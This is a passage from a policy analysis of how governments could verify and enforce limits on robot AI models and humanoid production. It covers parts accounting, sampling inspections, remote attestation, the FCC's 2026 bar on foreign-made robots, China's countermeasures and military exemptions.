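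A limit on data therefore depends largely on honest declarations, backed by audits and whistleblower protection. If a frontier company already had embedded evaluators, they could also check its robot recordings. False declarations would be risky for a company that collects data from thousands of customers' robots, because many employees, and possibly the robots' owners, would know about the recordings.

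### Factories and parts

There are still few enough humanoid makers to inspect. China has about 150, though many of these firms work on models or components as well as bodies. Inspectors can count the finished machines in a factory and compare the total with deliveries of parts. They can also use records from tax offices, landlords and component suppliers to detect false figures.

Some robot parts come from very few companies. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. These screws turn a motor's rotation into straight-line movement. Monitors could also track the scarce precision reducers in humanoid joints.

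Inspectors could use these parts to estimate hidden production, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose each of a company's humanoids needs 20 reducers. If the company buys 200,000 reducers and declares 8,000 robots, those robots contain 160,000 of the reducers. The other 40,000 might be spares, which an inspector could ask to see, or they might be inside 2,000 undeclared robots.

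Tracking parts works less well for common components. Car makers use the same batteries, cameras and laser sensors, and some now also build robots, so a large order could be for cars or robots. A manufacturer could also redesign its robots' joints to use a part that nobody tracks. Parts records are good evidence of a surge in production, but they can't reliably show whether a company has built a few hundred machines.

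### Sales and registration

Manufacturers give robots serial numbers and keep delivery and warranty records, which a regulator could use to identify the first buyer of most machines. Customs offices record imports. Some local governments in China subsidise humanoid purchases and presumably keep lists of the buyers.

A secondhand sale breaks this chain unless the law makes the new owner register. Plan A handles the same problem for chips by requiring permission to resell them. For robots, requiring the buyer and seller to notify a register would probably be enough, as many countries do for car sales. Leasing companies would be easier to supervise because they keep track of their own machines.

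Registration would also give inspectors a list from which to choose robots at random, but the list wouldn't include robots that people built from separately bought parts. Registering AI-controlled machines in people's homes would raise privacy concerns, so a legislature might limit the first version to businesses.

### Software updates

A manufacturer that sends updates over the internet usually knows which machine received which version and when. A regulator could require approval before an update goes out. It could also inspect one company's update logs and learn in an afternoon which versions thousands of robots had received.

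Owners can bypass the server, though. They might install software from a memory stick, replace the onboard computer or connect the robot to a model the manufacturer doesn't know about. Research laboratories routinely need to do these things. If a remote model does the robot's planning, its supplier can also improve the model without installing anything on the robot.

#### Asking a robot what it has loaded

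Remote attestation could detect tampering. A chip in the machine holds a secret key and uses it to sign a report of the software the machine has loaded. The report contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software that changes whenever the software does. An inspector anywhere in the world can compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

Harack and colleagues also describe "liveness pings", in which a device must answer coded messages every few seconds, so its owner would have little time to alter it unnoticed. But chips break and connections fail, so a missed reply alone doesn't prove cheating. A mobile robot in a basement, for example, might lose its connection several times a day.

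The method works only if the key stays secret, and robot owners have plenty of time to take their machines apart and look for it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check a finished advanced chip for hidden changes without destroying it. They also discuss permanently tying a device to one encrypted model. That might stop anyone from swapping the model, but it would also rule out updates, including fixes for dangerous faults.

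Inspecting the machine's hardware is an older idea that avoids some of these problems. CSET's *AI Verification* (2021) considers how to establish whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and which functions that AI could command. For example, an inspector might confirm that no wire connects the AI computer to a weapon. This would be less useful for a kitchen robot, because the arm that wipes the table can also pick up a knife.

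Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify compliance with detailed rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. They chose weapons because secrecy makes them the hardest case. Civilian robots should be easier to verify, since a warehouse owner has fewer reasons than an army to keep inspectors out.

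### Inspecting a sample of robots

Inspectors don't need to examine every robot to find out whether forbidden software is common. If a fraction p of a large fleet runs it, and inspectors choose n robots at random, the chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of a fleet breaks the rule, inspecting 300 robots chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one violation. That chance is nearly the same for a fleet of 20,000 humanoids as for one of 2 million. If each inspection took two hours, one person could finish in 15 working weeks. If only one robot in a thousand had the prohibited software, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance of finding it.

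This calculation assumes that the robot runs the same software during the inspection as it did before. An hour's warning may be enough for an owner to restore the approved version. If nine out of ten offenders did so, inspectors would find forbidden software on only 0.1 percent of robots, and their chance of catching anyone in 300 visits would fall to 26 percent, or to zero if every offender did.

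A company can change its robots' software after an inspection, which Harack and colleagues call the "software update problem". Inspectors could correctly find no violations in a company's fleet on Monday, and an update could put every robot in violation by Tuesday night. Violations also tend to be clustered, because one company can update all its robots together. If the inspections take 15 weeks, the company will know about them from the first day and can comply until they end.

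Random requests for signed software reports would help, provided that each robot had to answer within seconds. A tamper-resistant log would also help by letting inspectors check a robot's past activity, but it would need to record connections to remote models as well as every program the robot loaded. Without these tools, sampling can detect carelessness and features that are hard to change, such as an illegal gripper, but not a well-organised attempt to deceive.

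### What made Cruise's robotaxis stoppable

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers.

After the California DMV suspended its permit, Cruise took its driverless cars off the state's roads, and two days later it paused driverless operations in the rest of the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars. The DMV didn't need to inspect code, disable cars or find owners, because one company ran the whole fleet from its own depots, needed a permit to do so and hoped to get it back. Any robotaxi still driving in violation of the order would also have been easy to spot.

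The DMV still depended on Cruise for information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the car dragged the woman, while Cruise said it had shown the full recording. The suspension came three weeks after the crash. That delay may be tolerable for a single dangerous manoeuvre, but it would be far too long if someone had hijacked a fleet.

Most humanoids will be harder to recall this way if manufacturers sell them outright. A thousand robots may have a thousand different owners, who keep them indoors and need no permit. A legislature could recreate some of Cruise's situation by licensing companies that operate large fleets, and by requiring robots to stop working without a service that the manufacturer or model supplier can withdraw. But that would not stop a robot whose owner had modified it to work without the service.

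### Switching off a machine that falls over

An industrial robot arm normally has a red button that stops it and cuts the power to its motors. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so the same button may make it fall. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. A falling robot might also drop a box or a pan of hot water on the person who pressed the button.

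The usual alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot puts down its load, kneels or sits, and only then loses power. This takes time and relies on the robot's balance software, which may be the part that has failed. If the robot stops but stays powered so that it can stand, people nearby have to trust that it won't start moving again. A frame or tether could catch it, but would remove much of the benefit of having legs.

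In The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, Rocket Drew reports that manufacturers are working on safety standards for humanoids in industry, and that roboticists disagree about how strict these should be. ISO has been drafting one such standard, 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which must keep adjusting to stay upright. A strict standard might keep humanoids behind barriers for years, while a looser one would let them work near people sooner but with more reliance on software that nobody can fully test.

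The dispute matters less for enforcing a slowdown than for preventing accidents. If a company breaks a rule about training or sales, a regulator can order its robots to finish their tasks, return to their chargers and stay off. That would be closer to what happened to Cruise than to an emergency stop. An immediate power cut is essential only when the software may not obey, as in RAND's hijacking scenarios. A law written for those cases would have to allow for some robots falling when they lose power.

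### Which sample rules a regulator could enforce now

The table applies these findings to the two sample clauses, assuming that a government is enforcing them against companies in its own country.

| Requirement | Enforceable now? | Best evidence | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approval for training on more than 10,000 hours of recordings | Partly: mainly for companies with large fleets | Storage logs, audits, whistleblowers | Collect data quietly, copy it or underreport simulations |
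| A: test of the model on unfamiliar tasks | Yes, if the developer hands over the real model | Test results | Submit a weakened version |
| B: approval for selling a complete machine | Yes | Product tests, factory visits, sales and customs records | Build small numbers in undeclared workshops |
| B: approval for parts offered for assembly | Partly | Catalogues and suppliers' records | Buy the parts from separate companies |
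| B: exemption for machines that accept only approved software | Not reliably | Update logs and signed software reports | Remove the lock |

Illustration B's approval for complete machines is the most practical, because an inspector can measure how much a robot lifts without considering the software installed that day. The same factory and sales records could be used to check compliance with a cap on new robots, though counting the robots still in use would also require reports of scrapped ones.

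The exemption for locked machines should probably wait until independent testers have tried and failed to break the locks. Until then, a legislature could exempt excavators, fruit pickers and other familiar machines by type. It would have to revise the list often, but inspectors could recognise the machines on it.

Illustration A could begin as a duty to report large robot datasets and submit finished models for testing. Regulators would learn which companies were training general robot models, and how well those models performed on unfamiliar tasks, before deciding whether to refuse any approvals. A small team would still have a good chance of hiding its work.

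## Deciding how national security changes the scope

A government can inspect its own companies and demand their records, but it has much less power over companies in a rival country. The United States and China already treat robots as a security matter, and each has reasons to want the other's robots covered by a slowdown, since a foreign machine could spy on its owner and an army could use a general robot model. But each also fears losing an industrial race, and their armed forces will probably want exemptions.

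### Why security officials might want robots covered

A household robot carries cameras and microphones through rooms where people expect privacy. In February 2026, an engineer experimenting with his own robot vacuum found a flaw that gave him access to about 7,000 others in two dozen countries. *Year of the Robot* (Forrest and Caravello, 2026) reports that he could get live video, sound and maps of people's homes.

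A careless manufacturer in any country could leave such a flaw, so the incident is a better argument for security standards than for import limits. The country of origin matters more when the manufacturer answers to a hostile government. A company that controls its robots' updates could deliberately add a similar flaw to every machine it has sold, and an inspection before the sale would miss it because the harmful code would arrive later. A country that relied on foreign robots in its warehouses and power stations could also lose access to updates and spare parts in a crisis.

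A robot model that can handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms might also be able to load ammunition or search a building, even if its developer trained it only in kitchens. A government therefore has as much reason to keep developing such models at home as to limit them in a rival country.

A rule against spying needs to cover almost anything with a camera and a network connection, including robot vacuums. A rule to prevent a military advantage could leave out vacuums but would have to cover capable robot models, which are much harder to find.

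### The American bar on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new models of most mobile robots made abroad. It did this by adding the robots to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Companies need FCC authorisation before they can import, market or sell most electronic devices in the United States.

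The decision came from a group of security agencies convened by the White House. They sent the FCC a formal determination on 27 July, and the law then required the FCC to update the list. The FCC's notice (2026) gives two reasons: a break in the supply of foreign robots could harm the economy and national security, and connected robots could expose critical infrastructure to cyberattack. It also quotes the agencies' warning that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to watch Americans.

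The motive was partly industrial. The determination describes robotics as critical to reindustrialisation as well as to defence and homeland security, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

#### The definition

Part of this definition has already served as an example of a body-based test and of wording that covers remote software. Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out the whole of it. An "advanced robotic device" is a mobile machine that meets four conditions:

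- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or responding to its sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, movement, data collection or remote operation.

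The software can include an AI model's weights, but a robot can meet the definition without a learned model. A more capable model doesn't change the robot's status.

The definition excludes drones, underwater vehicles, connected cars, rail vehicles, medical devices and robots that are fixed in place. Drones have their own entry on the list. Because fixed robots are excluded, American factories can keep buying foreign welding arms, which do far more industrial work than humanoids.

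A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the robot must be manufactured in the United States, and that domestic components must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent for robots delivered from 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. For example, a humanoid assembled in Ohio from $20,000 of American parts and $10,000 of foreign parts has a domestic share of 67 percent, so it would pass if delivered in 2028 but fail if delivered in 2029.

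#### Exceptions and later changes

The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can exempt a robot or a class of robots if it decides that they don't pose the risks described. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that an applicant must disclose its ownership and the origin of every component, and commit to a schedule for moving production to the United States. It must then report progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

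The bar applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep importing and selling models that were already authorised, and owners can keep using the robots they have. The bar also does not affect federal government purchases or use. This is a surprising gap in a national security rule, although other purchasing laws may fill it.

The listing would also have stopped approved foreign robots from receiving security patches, but a waiver the FCC (2026) issued the same day allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least January 2029. These include patches and changes that keep a robot compatible with other systems. A slowdown that tried to freeze robots' abilities by blocking all updates would create the same problem, leaving known flaws open to attackers.

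The waiver might limit robots' capabilities by accident. An update that taught an approved Chinese humanoid to cook might not qualify, because it would do little to reduce harm. Cooley advises manufacturers seeking a waiver for hardware changes not to improve the device's performance or capability. If the FCC enforced these conditions strictly, it would control robot upgrades much as a short pause might, but only for foreign machines.

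In August, the FCC added guidance that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may count as advanced robotic devices even if they follow fixed paths. A separate rule, in force since 13 October, bars certain equipment that contains processing chips from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei. *Covered List Roundup* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that this rule applies no matter where the finished product is made.

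Waivers followed in the same month. Wiley's roundup describes the first one to allow hardware changes to a robot that already had authorisation. Intel received a one-year waiver because the bar might have disrupted its chip manufacturing for customers (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). Security aims can conflict in such cases, because keeping foreign robots out protects a factory from spying but may stop it from making chips that the country needs. A slowdown that restricted robots would prompt similar waiver requests, probably from the same industries.

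#### A limit on origin, not capability

The table compares the import bar with Illustration B, the sample clause on selling mobile robots that can lift five kilograms and carry out tasks chosen by a general model. It assumes each humanoid meets those conditions.

| Robot for sale in the United States | Import bar | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese robot vacuum weighing 4 kg with its dock | Barred unless exempted | No approval needed |
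| Chinese humanoid model that the FCC authorised before 28 July 2026 | Allowed, in any number | Approval needed |
| New American-made humanoid with 70 percent domestic parts, steered by a frontier model | Outside the bar until 2029 | Approval needed |
| The same humanoid with 60 percent domestic parts | Barred unless exempted | Approval needed |

The import bar does little to slow the accumulation of robots. Unitree's main existing products remain authorised (Ma 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*), so the company could sell more of them every year. The exemption process also requires foreign manufacturers to commit to American production, which adds factories.

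ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the ban's main target, but the same legal test applies to Japanese robots. Sidley contrasts the ban with a US rule on connected cars, which covers only products linked to China or Russia. Forrest and Caravello report that some companies that could no longer import robots have sued.

A slowdown could still use the FCC's authorisation process. Robot makers already apply for authorisation before selling a new model, and American regulators already have to decide which machines count as advanced robots. Congress could add a capability test to that process instead of creating a new one. Another agency would have to run the tests, because the FCC has expertise in radio signals but not in dexterity.

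### China's stake in robots

China's leaders want more robots. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan named embodied AI among the industries that should become new sources of growth. Guidelines from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2023 had called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. A treaty that capped robots would therefore require China to reverse a published industrial policy.

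It would also restrict an industry that China dominates. Forrest and Caravello cite estimates that China makes about 80 percent of the world's humanoids, while MERICS puts China's share of 2025 production at about 90 percent. China controls less of the supply chain. It is a major supplier of the rare earths used in motors, but German and Japanese companies make most of the precision ball screws that robots need.

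#### Nvidia's chips and Unitree's bodies

Chinese manufacturers also depend on the American company Nvidia, which supplies the onboard chips for many of their humanoids. Forrest and Caravello report that Nvidia is developing a robotics chip specifically for the Chinese market. US export controls have largely not restricted this trade.

American researchers, in turn, depend on Chinese robot bodies. In May 2026, Nvidia announced a reference humanoid, a design for university laboratories to build on. It combines a Unitree body with Nvidia's onboard computer and AI models. Writing in the Global Times, Ma quotes Chinese analysts who warn that the import bar could slow American robotics research. The newspaper is state media and has an interest in that conclusion, but laboratories that planned to buy Unitree's next model will have to find another supplier or hope for an exemption.

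Each government could use this dependence against the other. Washington could block sales of onboard processors, and Beijing could restrict rare earths or finished robots. Either step would slow robotics for a while, but it would also encourage the other country to make its own substitutes. A slowdown that relied on such pressure would weaken over time, unlike one based on limits both countries agreed to.

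#### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry called the import bar "unilateral bullying" and threatened countermeasures. On 5 August, it tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States, put seven American companies on a retaliation list, and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), by the Japanese trade security centre CISTEC, describes these measures as a reply to several American actions, including limits on drones, routers and undersea cables, and a ban on imports from 43 more Chinese companies over alleged human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The countermeasures are therefore little evidence of how much Beijing cares about robots in particular, but they suggest that any limit on Chinese robots would become part of a much wider trade dispute.

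China has also moved to keep its own AI technology at home. During the summer, officials consulted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting transfers of important training data abroad, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt.

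Under those distinctions, shipping a Chinese humanoid to Brazil might count as deploying a restricted model overseas if the robot carried the model in its onboard computer, but not if it reached the model over the internet. The controls could therefore push Chinese manufacturers towards remote planners, which are easier to switch off than onboard ones but give a foreign company a permanent connection to the robot. American security agencies would dislike that connection more than they would welcome the easier shutdown.

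Like the American bar, the draft restricts the movement of technology across a border but does not stop a company from making it more capable at home.

### The fear of losing an industrial race

Opponents of covering robots in an agreement can argue that a country with better robots will manufacture goods more cheaply and, in wartime, produce more weapons. If the agreement limited robots in the United States while China kept building them, the United States could come to depend on a rival for its industrial machinery. Chinese officials, in turn, could suspect that Washington wanted to limit robots because China was ahead.

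China's share of production is a strong objection to the United States limiting robot manufacture unilaterally. MERICS estimates that China made about 90 percent of the humanoids built in 2025, so even a complete American halt would have reduced world production by less than 10 percent. China could have made up the difference within months.

The national security argument is weaker against a joint limit, since neither side would gain on the other if both complied. Amodei would have democracies agree on limits among themselves before seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. That order may suit frontier models, where American companies lead, but it would work badly for humanoids because China, which makes most of them, would join last.

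The race argument also applies more strongly to some robots than others. Industrial arms and warehouse vehicles contribute directly to production, while a household humanoid that folds laundry adds almost nothing to military strength. A government worried about industrial power could accept limits on household robots long before limits on factory ones. The import bar does the reverse, covering robot vacuums and exempting fixed industrial arms, because it deals with spying as well as supply.

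### What armed forces are already exempt from

General rules on AI have usually not covered armed forces. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. Under the Act's recitals, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, as must a military system later used for civilian work.

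American policy regulates how the armed forces use AI in autonomous weapons but does not ban such weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use. The definition does not cover an unarmed robot that carries supplies, however capable its AI model is.

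The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these systems. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command would bring together the department's drone efforts. A slowdown that covered military robots would therefore arrive as the Pentagon was forming an organisation with its own budget and officers, and with reason to oppose the slowdown.

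International rules on autonomous weapons are at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting them after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

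The UN talks could eventually restrict how armies use robots to kill, but they are unlikely to restrict the training of a general robot model or the number of unarmed humanoids an army owns. Someone drafting a slowdown therefore cannot assume that the talks will cover what a military exemption leaves out of the slowdown.

### Whether a military exemption would defeat a civilian limit

How much a military exemption would weaken a slowdown depends on how much the exempt work overlaps with civilian work. None of the existing exemptions was written for a slowdown, so the cases below are worked examples.

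#### Models for a single military job

A defence contractor might train a small model that steers a drone around obstacles when its radio link fails. The model could not handle objects or follow general instructions, and would be little use in a warehouse or home. Exempting it would barely weaken a limit on general robot models. It would fall outside Illustration A anyway, because it would fail the handling tasks.

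#### A general model with a military customer

The result is very different if an army pays a robotics firm to develop a general model for moving supplies, repairing vehicles and treating casualties. Suppose the firm trains it on 100,000 hours of recordings, ten times the amount that requires approval under Illustration A. If the exemption covers all training for military purposes, the firm needs no approval, and it will own a model that could also do civilian work such as stocking shelves and cooking dinner.

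A clause modelled on the AI Act would apply the civilian rules as soon as the firm tried to sell the model to a supermarket. That would protect shoppers and workers until the model passed its tests. But it would not delay the model's development, as Illustration A is meant to. The firm's engineers would also know how to build the next model, and could use what they had learned in civilian projects.

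The firm might avoid the civilian rules by using the military model to generate training data for a smaller civilian one. A drafter could prevent this by requiring that all the recordings used to train the military model count towards the civilian model's total. The firm would then have to disclose facts about a military project, which the army might forbid.

The exemption would matter even more for frontier models. A limit meant to prevent loss of control works only if nobody trains a model that is too dangerous, and the danger remains when the customer is an army. If companies could escape the limit by winning defence contracts, those closest to the limit would be the most likely to win them.

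#### Bodies bought by an army

A limit on manufacture can still work with a military exemption if the exempt robots remain in military use. Suppose a country allows its manufacturers to sell 50,000 humanoids a year to civilians, while the army buys another 20,000 a year outside the limit and sells each one after four years. Once those sales begin, civilians will receive up to 70,000 humanoids a year, 40 percent more than the limit allows. Requiring a civilian permit for every surplus robot would prevent this excess.

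A permit would not remove the extra production capacity. The manufacturers would have factories able to make 70,000 humanoids a year, and could sell all of them to civilians as soon as the limit ended. If the limit is meant to prevent a sudden surge in robots that a new model could control, military robots should count towards the total from the start, because a hijacker would find them at least as useful as civilian ones.

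#### Sites that inspectors may not enter

Even a narrow national security exemption creates a problem of trust between rivals. An American inspector barred from a room in a Chinese robot factory could not tell whether it held a few bomb-disposal robots or a hidden production line. Nuclear inspections already have a similar problem, because the standard safeguards agreement allows a country without nuclear weapons to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as powering a submarine.

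Governments can count military robots without exposing as many secrets as they would by verifying limits on the robots' software. Arms control treaties have required the United States and Russia to exchange figures on missiles and bombers without revealing every detail of the weapons. Two governments could likewise declare how many humanoids their armed forces own and allow limited checks on the total. Showing which models those robots run would be much harder, because an inspector would need access to the computers that an army most wants to protect.

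A workable exemption would cover the use of specialised military robots but not the training of general models, and military humanoids would count towards any production limit. Armed forces may reject those terms. If they do, a civilian-only limit could still reduce accidents and protect some jobs, but it would be a poor way to prevent a race to develop general robot models.

### Comparing three scopes for an American–Chinese agreement

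The following comparison is an original analysis based on the evidence about the two countries' industries and what inspectors can check. No government has endorsed it. It assumes that the same limits apply to both countries from the same date.

| Scope | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | What each could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models only | The chance to extend its lead in frontier models, and better planners for its robots | The chance to catch up in frontier models, and better planners for its robots | Large training runs, with access to data centres and chip records |
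| General and robot models | Also, progress by its robot-model developers | Also, the software that would make its humanoids more useful | Models on sale and some large data collections, but not small training runs |
| Models and robot manufacture | Also, rapid growth of a domestic robot industry | Also, rapid growth of an industry it already leads | Finished robots in known factories, but small or military production less reliably |

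#### General models only

American companies lead in general models, so a freeze would preserve their advantage but stop them from increasing it. China would have to accept second place during the freeze, but it could keep building humanoids and improving the small models that control them. The United States could do the same, but with a much smaller industrial base.

This scope would move some of the competition from models to robots. Companies that could no longer spend money on larger general models might spend it on robot data and factories, where China would benefit from its lead in manufacturing. American negotiators would have to decide whether slowing progress towards dangerous general models was worth the risk of strengthening China's position in robotics. It probably would be if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared selling fewer humanoids.

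This scope is easier to verify, because frontier training is the hardest kind of training to hide and neither government would have to let foreign inspectors into its robot factories. The developer of a planner would also have little reason to claim that a huge training run was only for robotics, since the purpose would not affect whether the run was covered.

#### Adding robot models

Both countries would lose something important if the agreement also limited robot models. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence develop leading models in the United States, while China has many humanoids that need better software to be worth buying. This scope might attract negotiators because the losses look more even than under either of the others.

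But neither side could be confident that the other was complying, because small robot training runs are easy to hide and the resulting models could have military value. A government that suspected cheating would be tempted to train its own models in secret, even if it had joined in good faith. The agreement might then restrain open university research without stopping hidden military projects.

Governments could verify a limit on sales more easily. They could buy each other's robots, or inspect models offered to customers, and test them on unfamiliar tasks. The American import ban makes this testing slightly less useful because fewer new Chinese robots will reach the United States, although the government itself can still buy them. A limit on sales would slow the spread of more capable robot models but would not stop anyone from developing them.

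#### Adding robot manufacture

China would lose more at first from a limit on manufacturing because it makes more humanoids. The United States would give up future production, including the factories that the import ban is meant to attract. It would also have to tell foreign companies that had just committed to expanding in America to do so more slowly than planned.

How much each country would lose depends on the formula for limiting production. Plan A would let robot production grow fourfold each year. At that rate, based on MERICS's figures for 2025, China could make about 820,000 humanoids in 2028, and all other countries combined could make about 90,000. Applying the same growth rate to every country would preserve China's nine-to-one lead.

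An equal ceiling would have the opposite effect. Suppose each country could make no more than 100,000 humanoids a year and production quadrupled each year from its 2025 level. China would reach the ceiling in the second year. Even if the United States had made every humanoid built outside China in 2025, it would not reach the ceiling until the fourth year. China would probably see the two-year difference as an unearned advantage for the United States.

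Inspectors could check production better than they could check robot training. They could visit factories and compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025) reports that China's 2026 tariff schedule gives "intelligent bionic robots" their own customs code, which helps a little. Other countries would need matching codes, because a humanoid that leaves China under one description may be recorded elsewhere as general machinery. Customs records also don't cover robots sold domestically, which would be most of China's total if it met its industrial goals.

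#### Counting robots before limiting them

The two governments could exchange production figures without agreeing to a cap. Each would declare how many humanoids and other mobile robots with arms its factories made, including those for its armed forces, and let the other check a sample of factories. If production later rose quickly, each would have several years of records to use in negotiating a limit, and some experience of whether the other reported honestly.

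The United States could offer something in return for the figures, such as exemptions from the import bar for Chinese manufacturers that accept inspections and security tests. The current process would also require them to move production to America, so Washington would need to change its terms. China might still refuse, because detailed production records would show American officials which parts its factories cannot do without.
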